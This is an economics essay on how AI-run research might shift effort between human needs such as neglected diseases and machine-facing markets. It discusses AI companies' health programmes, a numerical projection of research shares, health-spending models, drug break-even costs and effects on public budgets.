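The streetlight effect is economists' name for researchers' tendency to study what they have data on, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. AlphaFold depended on a public archive of about 130,000 different protein structures that scientists had solved since the 1970s, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Most diseases of poor countries have no comparable archive, and patients who rarely see a doctor leave few medical records to build one from.

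AI-run research also favours questions whose answers are quick and inexpensive to check. A computer can test software or check a formal proof in seconds, so an AI system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. Developers can also use the record of which attempts succeeded to train the next model. With $1 million for testing, a system could check 100 million answers at one cent each, but only ten if each needed a $100,000 protein structure. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude accelerates protein design* that checking results is more complex and expensive in the life sciences.

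Mathematics is good evidence that demand isn't the only influence on what AI-run research covers. Hardly anyone pays for theorems, yet AI companies have put a lot of work into proving them, partly because a proof is easy to check and partly because a famous one is good publicity.

Under the earlier formula for research effort, if λ is 1/2 and two fields have equally large markets, the field where research costs half as much attracts four times the effort. Software could therefore draw AI research away from medicine even if people spent as much on medicine as firms did on software.

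Some of medicine's disadvantage is hard to remove. Narasimhan estimates that a drug takes about 12 years to get from a finished candidate to approval. About 40 percent of that time goes to information and organisation, which AI could cut sharply. The rest is waiting for cells, animals and patients to respond. He expects AI to shorten the total to seven or eight years, and thinks it might raise the share of drugs that succeed from 8 to 16 percent.

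Better tools won't necessarily make researchers bolder. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how different the ideas they combine should be. Combining distant ideas fails more often but earns more when it works. AI makes such combinations easier, so at first firms try more distant ones. But AI also helps their rivals, and a discovery earns money only until someone makes a better one. Under some conditions, once AI does a large enough share of the work, discoveries replace one another so quickly that firms go back to small improvements.

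A funder who wants AI to work on a neglected need may have to pay for data before paying for research. Every later AI model can then use that data.

### Anthropic's programmes for neglected diseases

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a set of tools for researchers, and announced that it would develop drugs itself. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said the programmes would focus on neglected diseases outside the scope of traditional drug companies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic unveils Claude Science for scientific research* (2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic is doing this because the work fits its mission and because doing drug research itself should help it build better tools to sell to the rest of the industry.

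Anthropic has confirmed that it runs its own biology laboratory near San Francisco, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). The first programmes it has described, in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), are for rare muscular dystrophies in children.

They came with the purchase of Mithril Medicine, whose only employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. He had used Claude to manage contracts, deliveries and experiments at 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, one treatment went from an idea to tests in mice, with encouraging early results. The journalist 龙 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that human trials could start at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

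Muscular dystrophy is neglected in a different sense from sleeping sickness. Few children have these forms of it, but those in rich countries have insurers, and a company that develops a drug can use the Orphan Drug Act and may win a priority review voucher. Anthropic's other early work is also on rare genetic diseases. Anthropic had Claude analyse 100 of them, which took under an hour and produced 32 candidates for further screening on a computer. It also offers researchers who study these diseases up to $50,000 each in Claude credits, which pay for computing but don't cover the experiments that would show whether an idea works.

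Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation aims more directly to help poor patients. The partners have committed $200 million over four years in grants, Claude credits and technical support. Anthropic says it wants to extend the benefits of AI "in areas where markets alone will not". The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries, beginning with polio, the virus HPV and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. HPV causes cervical cancer and kills about 350,000 people a year, 90 percent of them in those countries. The partners plan to use Claude to screen possible vaccines and treatments before laboratory work starts, and to make forecasts of malaria and tuberculosis easier to use.

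The partnership also pays for education and farming work. The partners will publicly release datasets on local crops and tests of how well AI models answer farmers' questions. A lack of this kind of data kept breeders working on the corn rootworm instead of the stalk borer, so it could prove more valuable than its cost suggests.

Anthropic's partnership with the Gates Foundation is small next to Anthropic's research spending. It averages $50 million a year, some of it from the foundation and some of it in credits. At the pace of early 2026, Anthropic spends about $19.5 billion a year on research, so the partnership would be about a quarter of 1 percent of that even if Anthropic paid for all of it. The partnership also diversifies the funding of neglected diseases less than a new donor would, because the Gates Foundation already provides most of the philanthropic money.

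Anthropic's commercial work in biology is larger than the Gates partnership. In 2026 it paid about $400 million, twice what the partnership will spend in four years, for Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*, Kauderer-Abrams wants biologists everywhere to rely on Claude for a sizeable part of their research, as programmers already do for coding.

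Six organisations that develop drugs or invest in them are also working with Anthropic, mostly on diseases that have well-insured patients:

- Generate Biomedicines used Claude to redesign part of a cell therapy for solid tumours, and immune cells then made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise cancer.
- Divergence Labs, which works on food allergies, got about 35,000 antibody designs in a month. In early tests, three of them removed the antibody behind allergic reactions from immune cells better than the standard drug did.
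- Enveda had Claude check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. It found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven that they had missed, and the staff time needed fell by 89 percent.

The companies involved reported these results, and none shows that a patient has benefited. But they show AI reducing costs across much of drug development, including paperwork. Those savings would help a non-profit such as DNDi as much as a large company.

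### Google, Isomorphic Labs and OpenAI

Google has divided its biology work in a way that closely follows the market. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions, and in 2022 it added proteins from organisms behind 17 neglected tropical diseases. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative has used AlphaFold in its research. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company also led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, handles drug development. In 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth nearly $3 billion, though only $82.5 million was due upfront, and in 2025 it raised $600 million. Its own programmes have concentrated on cancer and immune disorders.

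This division makes sense for Google because, once it had paid for the predictions, sharing them for neglected diseases cost it almost nothing, whereas clinical trials cost as much for a parasitic disease as for cancer. Free tools from AI companies are therefore likely to be more common than free drugs.

OpenAI sells health tools too. In April 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery (Poltorak, 2026, *Researchers say Anthropic’s release of Claude Science will help*). Earlier that year it released ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records. Its largest commitment comes from the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which owned about 26 percent of the company after a reorganisation in October 2025. The foundation then promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion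 within a year across all its work, with Alzheimer's disease among its first priorities in health.

The $25 billion is about six times what all surveyed funders spend on neglected diseases in a year, so the foundation could change that field. But the promise had no deadline and no set amount for health. Alzheimer's already received far more research money per DALY than malaria or tuberculosis.

The foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. If AI companies come to own much of the economy, their foundations will have more money for medicine just as ordinary customers have less. But a fall in AI shares would shrink the foundation.

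Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors may therefore pay for unprofitable research, but they have no duty to spend any particular amount on human needs. After the company lists its shares, its seven founders will together control 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters. So research on the diseases these companies have taken up depends on a small number of people, as neglected-disease research already did.

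### The price of changing the subject

When money moves from one field to another, not all researchers follow, because switching is difficult. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers measured how much money it takes to get them to switch. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites scientists to apply. Myers compared the wording of these invitations with scientists' earlier publications. Few scientists applied for topics far from their own, and it took a substantial amount of money to persuade one to change direction even slightly. But the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

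Like the car makers' engineers, scientists have knowledge, equipment and colleagues suited to one subject. An AI model has few of these ties. It can read the literature on malaria and on chip cooling in the same day, using the same data centre. Tranbarger's use of 11 laboratories suggests that even experiments can be less of an obstacle when one person with an AI assistant can hire laboratories as needed.

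Suppose that changing topic costs a human team $1 million in lost time and new equipment, and an AI-run team $50,000. A malaria fund that offers $200,000 more than the teams earn now will attract the AI-run team but not the human one. Pull incentives are therefore much more effective with AI-run teams. But if a chip maker then offers $200,000 more than the malaria fund, the AI-run team will leave, while a human team working on malaria would stay.

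The difficulty of switching subjects has protected medical research from sudden changes in demand. If AI does the research, most of this protection disappears, and research could respond to spending faster and more strongly than in the historical studies of drugs. Some protection will remain where research needs infected fields, animal colonies or hospitals with trained staff, because these can't be switched quickly to another subject.

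Human researchers can also change fields quickly when they have a good enough reason. Most sponsors of Covid trials had not recently run a trial on respiratory infections. Money was only one of their reasons, and an AI system will act on the others only if its developers or users want it to.

### Whose problems an inventor notices

Markets and data don't fully explain what people invent. In *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), Rembrand Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson used software to sort about 440,000 American biomedical patents from 1976 to 2010 by whether they addressed women's health, men's health or neither. All-female teams were 35 percent more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. The difference remained within narrow fields of research, so women's choice of specialities was not the only reason for it.

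Who the inventor is seems to affect which health problems get worked on, plausibly because people notice problems they have had themselves or seen in people close to them. Market size alone wouldn't explain this, since women are half of all patients and have insurance in rich countries. Few inventors were women, and Koning and colleagues estimate that if women had produced as many biomedical patents as men, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions for women's health.

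An AI inventor can't learn of a need from its own illness or a sister's endometriosis, so the needs it identifies depend on its training data and on what its user asks. This could be an improvement in one respect, because a model trained on millions of patients' accounts could list unmet needs for any group in minutes, including groups with very few inventors. But people who write little online and rarely see a doctor are missing from much of that material, and a model trained on old patents and papers will also have learned the omissions in them.

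The person who asks the question probably matters more. Claude found 32 candidates among rare genetic diseases because somebody at Anthropic asked about those diseases. People at the Gates partnership put HPV and pre-eclampsia, which mainly harm women in poor countries, on its list. Researchers could repeat Koning and colleagues' test on inventions that AI systems produce, comparing the results when users name a disease with those when users ask only for something profitable.

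## A projection for human-facing research

Even if machines made most purchases, people might still get more research than they do now. The following calculation illustrates when that would happen. Its starting values and growth rates are only examples, so it is not a forecast.

Suppose that human demand starts at 80 units of yearly spending and machine demand at 20. After inflation, human demand grows by 2 percent a year and machine demand by 15 percent. Machine demand overtakes human demand in the twelfth year. After 20 years human demand is 119 and machine demand is 327, so the human share has fallen from 80 to 27 percent, even though people spend 49 percent more than at the start. The whole economy has grown by nearly 8 percent a year on average, far faster than rich countries grow today.

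By the earlier formula for research effort, if both kinds of research cost the same,

$$\frac{z_h}{z_m}=\left(\frac{M_h}{M_m}\right)^{1+\varepsilon},$$

where $z$ is effort, $M$ is spending, ε is the elasticity of innovation, and the letters $h$ and $m$ stand for human and machine. With the elasticity of 0.23 that Dubois and colleagues measured for drugs, the exponent is 1.23. Human-facing research then starts with 85 percent of all effort and ends with 22 percent.

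### Share and amount

Whether human-facing research shrinks depends on how much total research grows. If the total is fixed, human-facing research falls by 74 percent, and firms serving machines bid up the cost of a research team to 4.4 times its old level. If the total grows to 3.8 times its old level, human-facing research stays at its old level. If firms can hire any number of extra teams at the old cost, human-facing research grows by 63 percent and machine-facing research by much more.

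The table gives results for higher elasticities and for human spending that shrinks by 2 percent a year. The last column assumes that total research grows as fast as total spending.

| Elasticity of innovation | Human spending, yearly change | Human-facing share of effort, start and end | Growth in total research needed to keep the amount level | Change in the amount if research grows with spending |
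|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | +2% | 85%, 22% | 3.8 times | +18% |
| 1 | +2% | 94%, 12% | 8.1 times | −45% |
| 4 | +2% | 99.9%, 0.6% | 159 times | −97% |
| 0.23 | −2% | 85%, 10% | 8.7 times | −56% |
| 1 | −2% | 94%, 3% | 36 times | −90% |

If human spending grows and research keeps pace with total spending, human-facing research grows only when the elasticity is below about 0.4. The best available estimates, which come from drug studies, fall on both sides of 0.4, so they don't settle whether the amount of human-facing research would rise or fall.

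If human spending shrinks, the outlook is worse in every case. Even with an elasticity of 0.23 and an unlimited supply of research teams at the old cost, human-facing research falls by 39 percent. Only cheaper research or another source of money could then prevent a decline.

A low elasticity also means that losing researchers reduces results less, because results depend less on the amount of effort. In the case with a fixed total and growing human spending, the number of new human-facing products falls by 22 percent if the elasticity is 0.23, but by 65 percent if it is 1.

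The projection also depends on the starting point. The formula counts 85 percent of today's research as human-facing, which is probably too high, since makers of computer hardware and software already account for about two-fifths of spending by the largest corporate researchers. If human-facing research started with half of all effort, the same change in spending would cut its share to 5 percent, and total research would have to grow tenfold to keep the amount of human-facing research constant. The growth rate of machine demand makes a similar difference. If it were 10 percent a year instead of 15, human-facing research would fall from 85 to 46 percent of all effort.

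### How fast could total research grow?

Total research could grow very quickly if AI systems do it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) calculates that, with AI software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of these chips has doubled about every ten months. If a tenth of it went to research and the doubling continued, human and virtual researchers together would reach 3.8 times today's number of human researchers in about four years.

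Drug trials need patients, and more computing can't replace them. Suppose hospitals have room for 100 new trials a year, and AI raises the number of promising drugs from 200 to 2,000. Companies can then choose better drugs to test, but they still can't test more than 100 a year. The computing used for research could therefore grow many times over while the number of new treatments barely changed. AI might ease the shortage of trial capacity a little if it displaced office workers who could retrain as trial staff. Chip design has fewer such limits, so machine-facing research would probably gain more from the same growth in computing.

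Keeping the amount of research constant is also a low standard. In many of the growth models that Trammell and Korinek review, ideas become harder to find as a field advances, so a constant number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. They cite an estimate for the American economy implying that doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology only about 26 percent better than it would otherwise be.

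### Why estimates from small changes may not hold for large ones

In the projection, the ratio of human to machine demand falls from 4 to about 0.36 over 20 years, an 11-fold drop. None of the drug studies covered a change nearly that large, and most compared one type of drug with another.

The elasticity of 4 comes from Acemoglu and Linn's study of ageing drug buyers and describes shifts between categories of drugs, not between medicine and chips. Applied to people and machines, it implies that human-facing research starts with 99.9 percent of all effort, which is plainly false. An elasticity of 1 is a more reasonable high case, unless AI-run research turns out to switch subjects very easily.

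A low elasticity can also hide a threshold below which research stops. In Dubois and colleagues' simplest model, the number of drugs for a disease is

$$N\propto\sqrt{\frac{m}{K}},$$

where $m$ is potential demand and $K$ is the cost of developing a drug. If a disease has enough patients to support four drugs and demand falls by three-quarters, two drugs remain. The loss is modest because each remaining drug has fewer rivals and can charge more. If demand falls to a sixteenth of its original level, one drug remains. A further fall leaves none, and patients lose far more when the last drug disappears than when the fourth does. Estimates from growing markets with several drugs give no warning of this.

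In a second version of the model, companies also choose how good to make each drug, and they spend more on quality when the market is large. As a market shrank, they would therefore develop fewer drugs and put less work into each one, and a count of new drugs would not measure the loss of quality.

Path dependence, which kept car makers inventing for combustion engines, can also make the response larger. An elasticity measured over five or ten years would then understate the response over 20 years.

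### Richer people buy more medicine

If human incomes grow, medical research may do better than other human-facing research. A third car adds less to a rich person's life than the first did, but another year of life remains valuable. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) uses this idea to explain why health's share of American spending rose from 5 percent in 1950 to 15 percent in 2000.

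In a simple version of their model, a person's lifetime satisfaction is the number of years lived times the satisfaction per year,

$$u(c)=b-\frac{1}{c},$$

where $c$ is yearly consumption of everything except health care. However much the person consumes, satisfaction in any one year can't exceed $b$, so the only way to gain much more is to live longer. Measured in consumption, a year of life is worth $bc^2-c$.

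If $b$ is 5, a year of life is worth 4 times a year's consumption when $c$ is 1, and 9 times when $c$ is 2. How much to spend on health also depends on how much that spending lengthens life. Suppose 1 percent more spending lengthens life by 0.05 percent. The best ratio of health spending to other consumption is then 0.05 × 4, or 0.2, when $c$ is 1, and 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, when $c$ is 2. Health's share of spending should therefore rise from 17 to 31 percent as $c$ doubles.

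Hall and Jones's full model includes age, economic growth and medical progress. In most versions, the best health share for the United States is above 30 percent by 2050, with a range from 23 to 45 percent across versions. The share rises only if extra consumption loses value quickly enough. When Hall and Jones assume that it loses value more slowly, the best share gradually falls, because extra health spending also brings diminishing gains.

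Some evidence supports Hall and Jones. Two studies they cite found that the value people put on their lives grew about twice as fast as income. NBER Reporter's *Research Summary* (2013) adds that health's share of GDP has risen in every OECD country with data since 1960. But Hall and Jones acknowledge that earlier studies of individual Americans found that health spending rose less than in proportion to income. They suggest that insurance hides the full effect of income by limiting people's choices, but leave this for later research to check.

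In the projection, human spending grows by 49 percent. Health spending would roughly double under the simple model above, assuming a constant population. Its share of total demand would still fall from 13 to 6 percent, because machine demand grows even faster. So Hall and Jones give a good reason to expect more medical research, but not to expect medicine to keep its share.

By the same reasoning, if people become poorer, their health spending will fall faster than their total spending. In the simple model, if human spending shrinks by 2 percent a year for 20 years, it falls by a third and health spending falls by 55 percent. Insurance and public health care would probably reduce that fall if they were still funded.

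### Would researchers follow?

In a draft of *Life and Growth*, Jones (2013) applies this reasoning to research. In his model, ideas either raise consumption or save lives, and a planner who wants the best for people divides scientists between the two. As people get richer, each life becomes more valuable, but there are fewer early deaths left to prevent. Nearly all scientists eventually work on saving lives if the value of life rises faster than preventable deaths fall, and on raising consumption if it rises more slowly.

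The first outcome occurs if γ > 1 + β, where γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (2 in the simple model above) and β is the percentage by which death rates fall when health spending grows by 1 percent. Between 1960 and 2007, American death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while health spending rose by 4.1 percent, so Jones puts β at about 0.29. That is probably too high, because health spending did not cause the whole decline in deaths. The first outcome, which favours medicine, therefore occurs if γ is above about 1.3. Studies of financial markets and labour supply suggest that it is, but some studies of how people spread their spending over time suggest a value below 1.

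Jones finds that American research did move in this direction. Health's share of all research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to 25 percent in 2007. Across eight rich countries, including the United States, it rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Computing also advanced rapidly in these decades, so a booming machine industry did not prevent health's share from growing. But human consumption remained the largest part of the economy throughout, so this history doesn't show what would happen if it became a small part.

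Jones notes that his model uses a planner rather than a market, and that something else may have caused both health spending and health research to rise. In the published version, Jones (2016), he concludes that society may come to value safety over growth in consumption. That conclusion depends on people making the choice, because nothing in the model would lead an owner who only wants more machines to spend on medicine.

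### When a small market is large enough

Cheaper research could keep some human-facing work profitable even in a shrinking market. A company expects to break even on a drug if

$$n\,r\,\mu\,T\ge K.$$

Here $n$ is the number of patients, $r$ is the yearly revenue from each, μ is the fraction of that revenue left after making and selling the drug, $T$ is the number of years of sales, with later years counted for less, and $K$ is the development cost, including failures. The earlier break-even figure of $130 million a year comes from setting $K$ at $800 million, μ at one half and $T$ at about 12.3. Twenty years of sales count as about 12.3 years at the discount rate Dubois and colleagues use. A drug could earn $130 million a year from 100,000 patients paying $1,300 a year each, for example.

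If AI made everything before clinical trials free, $K$ would fall by about a third, since trials make up roughly two-thirds of the cost. The drug would then need $87 million a year. That saving would almost exactly offset a 2 percent annual decline in spending over 20 years. If trials also cost half as much, $43 million a year would be enough, and many rare diseases could support a drug even if spending on them fell by half.

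Savings of this kind don't help patients who can't pay at all. Sleeping sickness has fewer than 1,000 reported cases a year, so even $43 million would come to more than $43,000 per patient.

Cheaper research can also reduce the share of research that is human-facing while increasing the amount. Suppose AI cuts the cost of machine-facing research by 90 percent but the cost of human-facing research by only a third. With an elasticity of 0.23, the human-facing share after 20 years is under 3 percent, compared with 22 percent without the savings. But if the supply of research teams is unlimited, the amount of human-facing research is about 65 percent higher than without the savings, so a falling share is a poor warning sign by itself.

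### Research and money from the machine economy

Some machine-facing research would help people directly, as the comparison between general knowledge and knowledge of particular pests suggested. If total research doubles over the 20 years and the elasticity is 0.23, human-facing research falls by 47 percent. People would still benefit from research as much as before if an hour of machine-facing research helped them 29 percent as much as an hour of human-facing research. If total research triples, 8 percent is enough.

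That seems achievable for work on AI models, electricity or robots, which hospitals can use too. But the calculation treats all useful research as interchangeable. A better chip can help a biologist find a malaria drug, but someone still has to pay for the clinical trial.

Owners of machines could pay for human-facing research. In the last year of the projection, 5 percent of machine demand is about 16 units, and health spending in the simple model is about 27 units. Giving that 5 percent to medicine would raise health spending by 60 percent. Forethought lists philanthropy among the things some rich people may never have enough of. However, its example is a donor who values every happy mind equally and could create artificial ones. If that became cheaper than saving a human life, such a donor might fund data centres instead of malaria research.

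AI companies could also promise to share exceptional profits before they know how rich they will become. Korinek and Lockwood discuss these promises, called windfall clauses. They prefer arrangements like these and public investment funds to waiting for a crisis, because they work as insurance. If AI is less profitable than expected, the companies give up little. But a windfall clause is voluntary and need not mention research, so its value to patients depends on its terms and who can enforce them.

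AI systems that controlled resources might also pay for human needs if developers had given them that aim. Nobody yet has evidence of how such a system would spend its own money over decades.

### Competition for land, energy and computing

Machines could harm human-facing research by making its inputs and people's necessities more expensive, even if they took none of its customers. Chip rental prices and the cost of reserving power for the eastern United States have already risen as demand from AI has grown.

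Korinek and Stiglitz (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, work out what happens when machines do the same work as people. Adding a machine worker lowers human wages, and existing workers lose exactly as much as the owners of the other inputs, such as equipment and land, gain. If labour works mainly with equipment, firms build more of it and wages can recover. If labour depends on land, which firms can't build, everyone competes for the same land as machine workers multiply, its owners collect the gains, and real wages fall.

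People can lose out even if their wages recover, because they also need somewhere to live. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where the rich take the best central locations, so workers have to move further out and commute for longer.

People with little money to spare could have much less to spend on medicine. Suppose a household has $20,000 a year and spends half of it on housing, food and energy. If those prices rise by 50 percent while its income and the amounts it buys stay the same, it has $5,000 left for medicine and everything else instead of $10,000.

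It is unclear how soon this would happen. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5 percent, with no noticeable rise, and note that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. They doubt that resources will stop growth in the foreseeable future. But even in their models with a modest resource constraint, wages can fall if machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Local shortages can also arrive much sooner than global ones, because sunlight in one region doesn't lower electricity prices in a distant one.

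The price effect would also direct research toward scarce resources. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that if land becomes the main limit on production and is hard to replace, all technical progress in the long run will go into making land more productive. People could benefit from the results, such as crops that yield more per hectare.

They also note that a tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, so a government could tax its rising value and compensate workers without discouraging production. Korinek and Lockwood argue that a tax on computing is less suitable while people are still the main consumers, because it discourages investment. Such a tax would also make AI-run medical research more expensive unless the government exempted that research.

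### Public budgets and the poorest patients

Governments pay for much of the research that markets neglect, and in rich countries they rely heavily on taxes on wages. If wages are 60 percent of GDP, a 25 percent tax on them raises 15 percent of GDP. If wages fall to 45 percent of GDP, the same tax raises about 11 percent. GDP then has to grow by a third to keep revenue the same.

Rapid growth from AI could easily achieve that. But displaced workers would need support at the same time, and a government can postpone a research grant more easily than a pension. Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to expand consumption taxes now, run them better and reduce evasion. Taxes on AI services that people buy for themselves would come later, once labour had lost much of its importance. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, disagrees and advises governments not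 to base tax changes on an expected decline in labour income. If she is right, research budgets face no special threat from AI, and the projection's case of shrinking human spending is also less likely.

Total human spending could keep growing while the poorest people spent less each year. Suppose the poorer half of the population starts with 16 of the 80 units of human demand, and its spending falls by 3 percent a year. After 20 years it spends fewer than 9 units. Total human demand can still reach 119 units if the richer half's spending grows by 2.75 percent a year.

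For diseases that mainly affect the poorer half, the market would shrink by 46 percent. With an elasticity of 0.23 and an unlimited supply of research teams, research on those diseases would fall by about 53 percent, even though research for people as a whole would increase. Poor patients would still benefit from richer people's spending on cancer and heart disease, but that spending would help those with malaria or tuberculosis far less.
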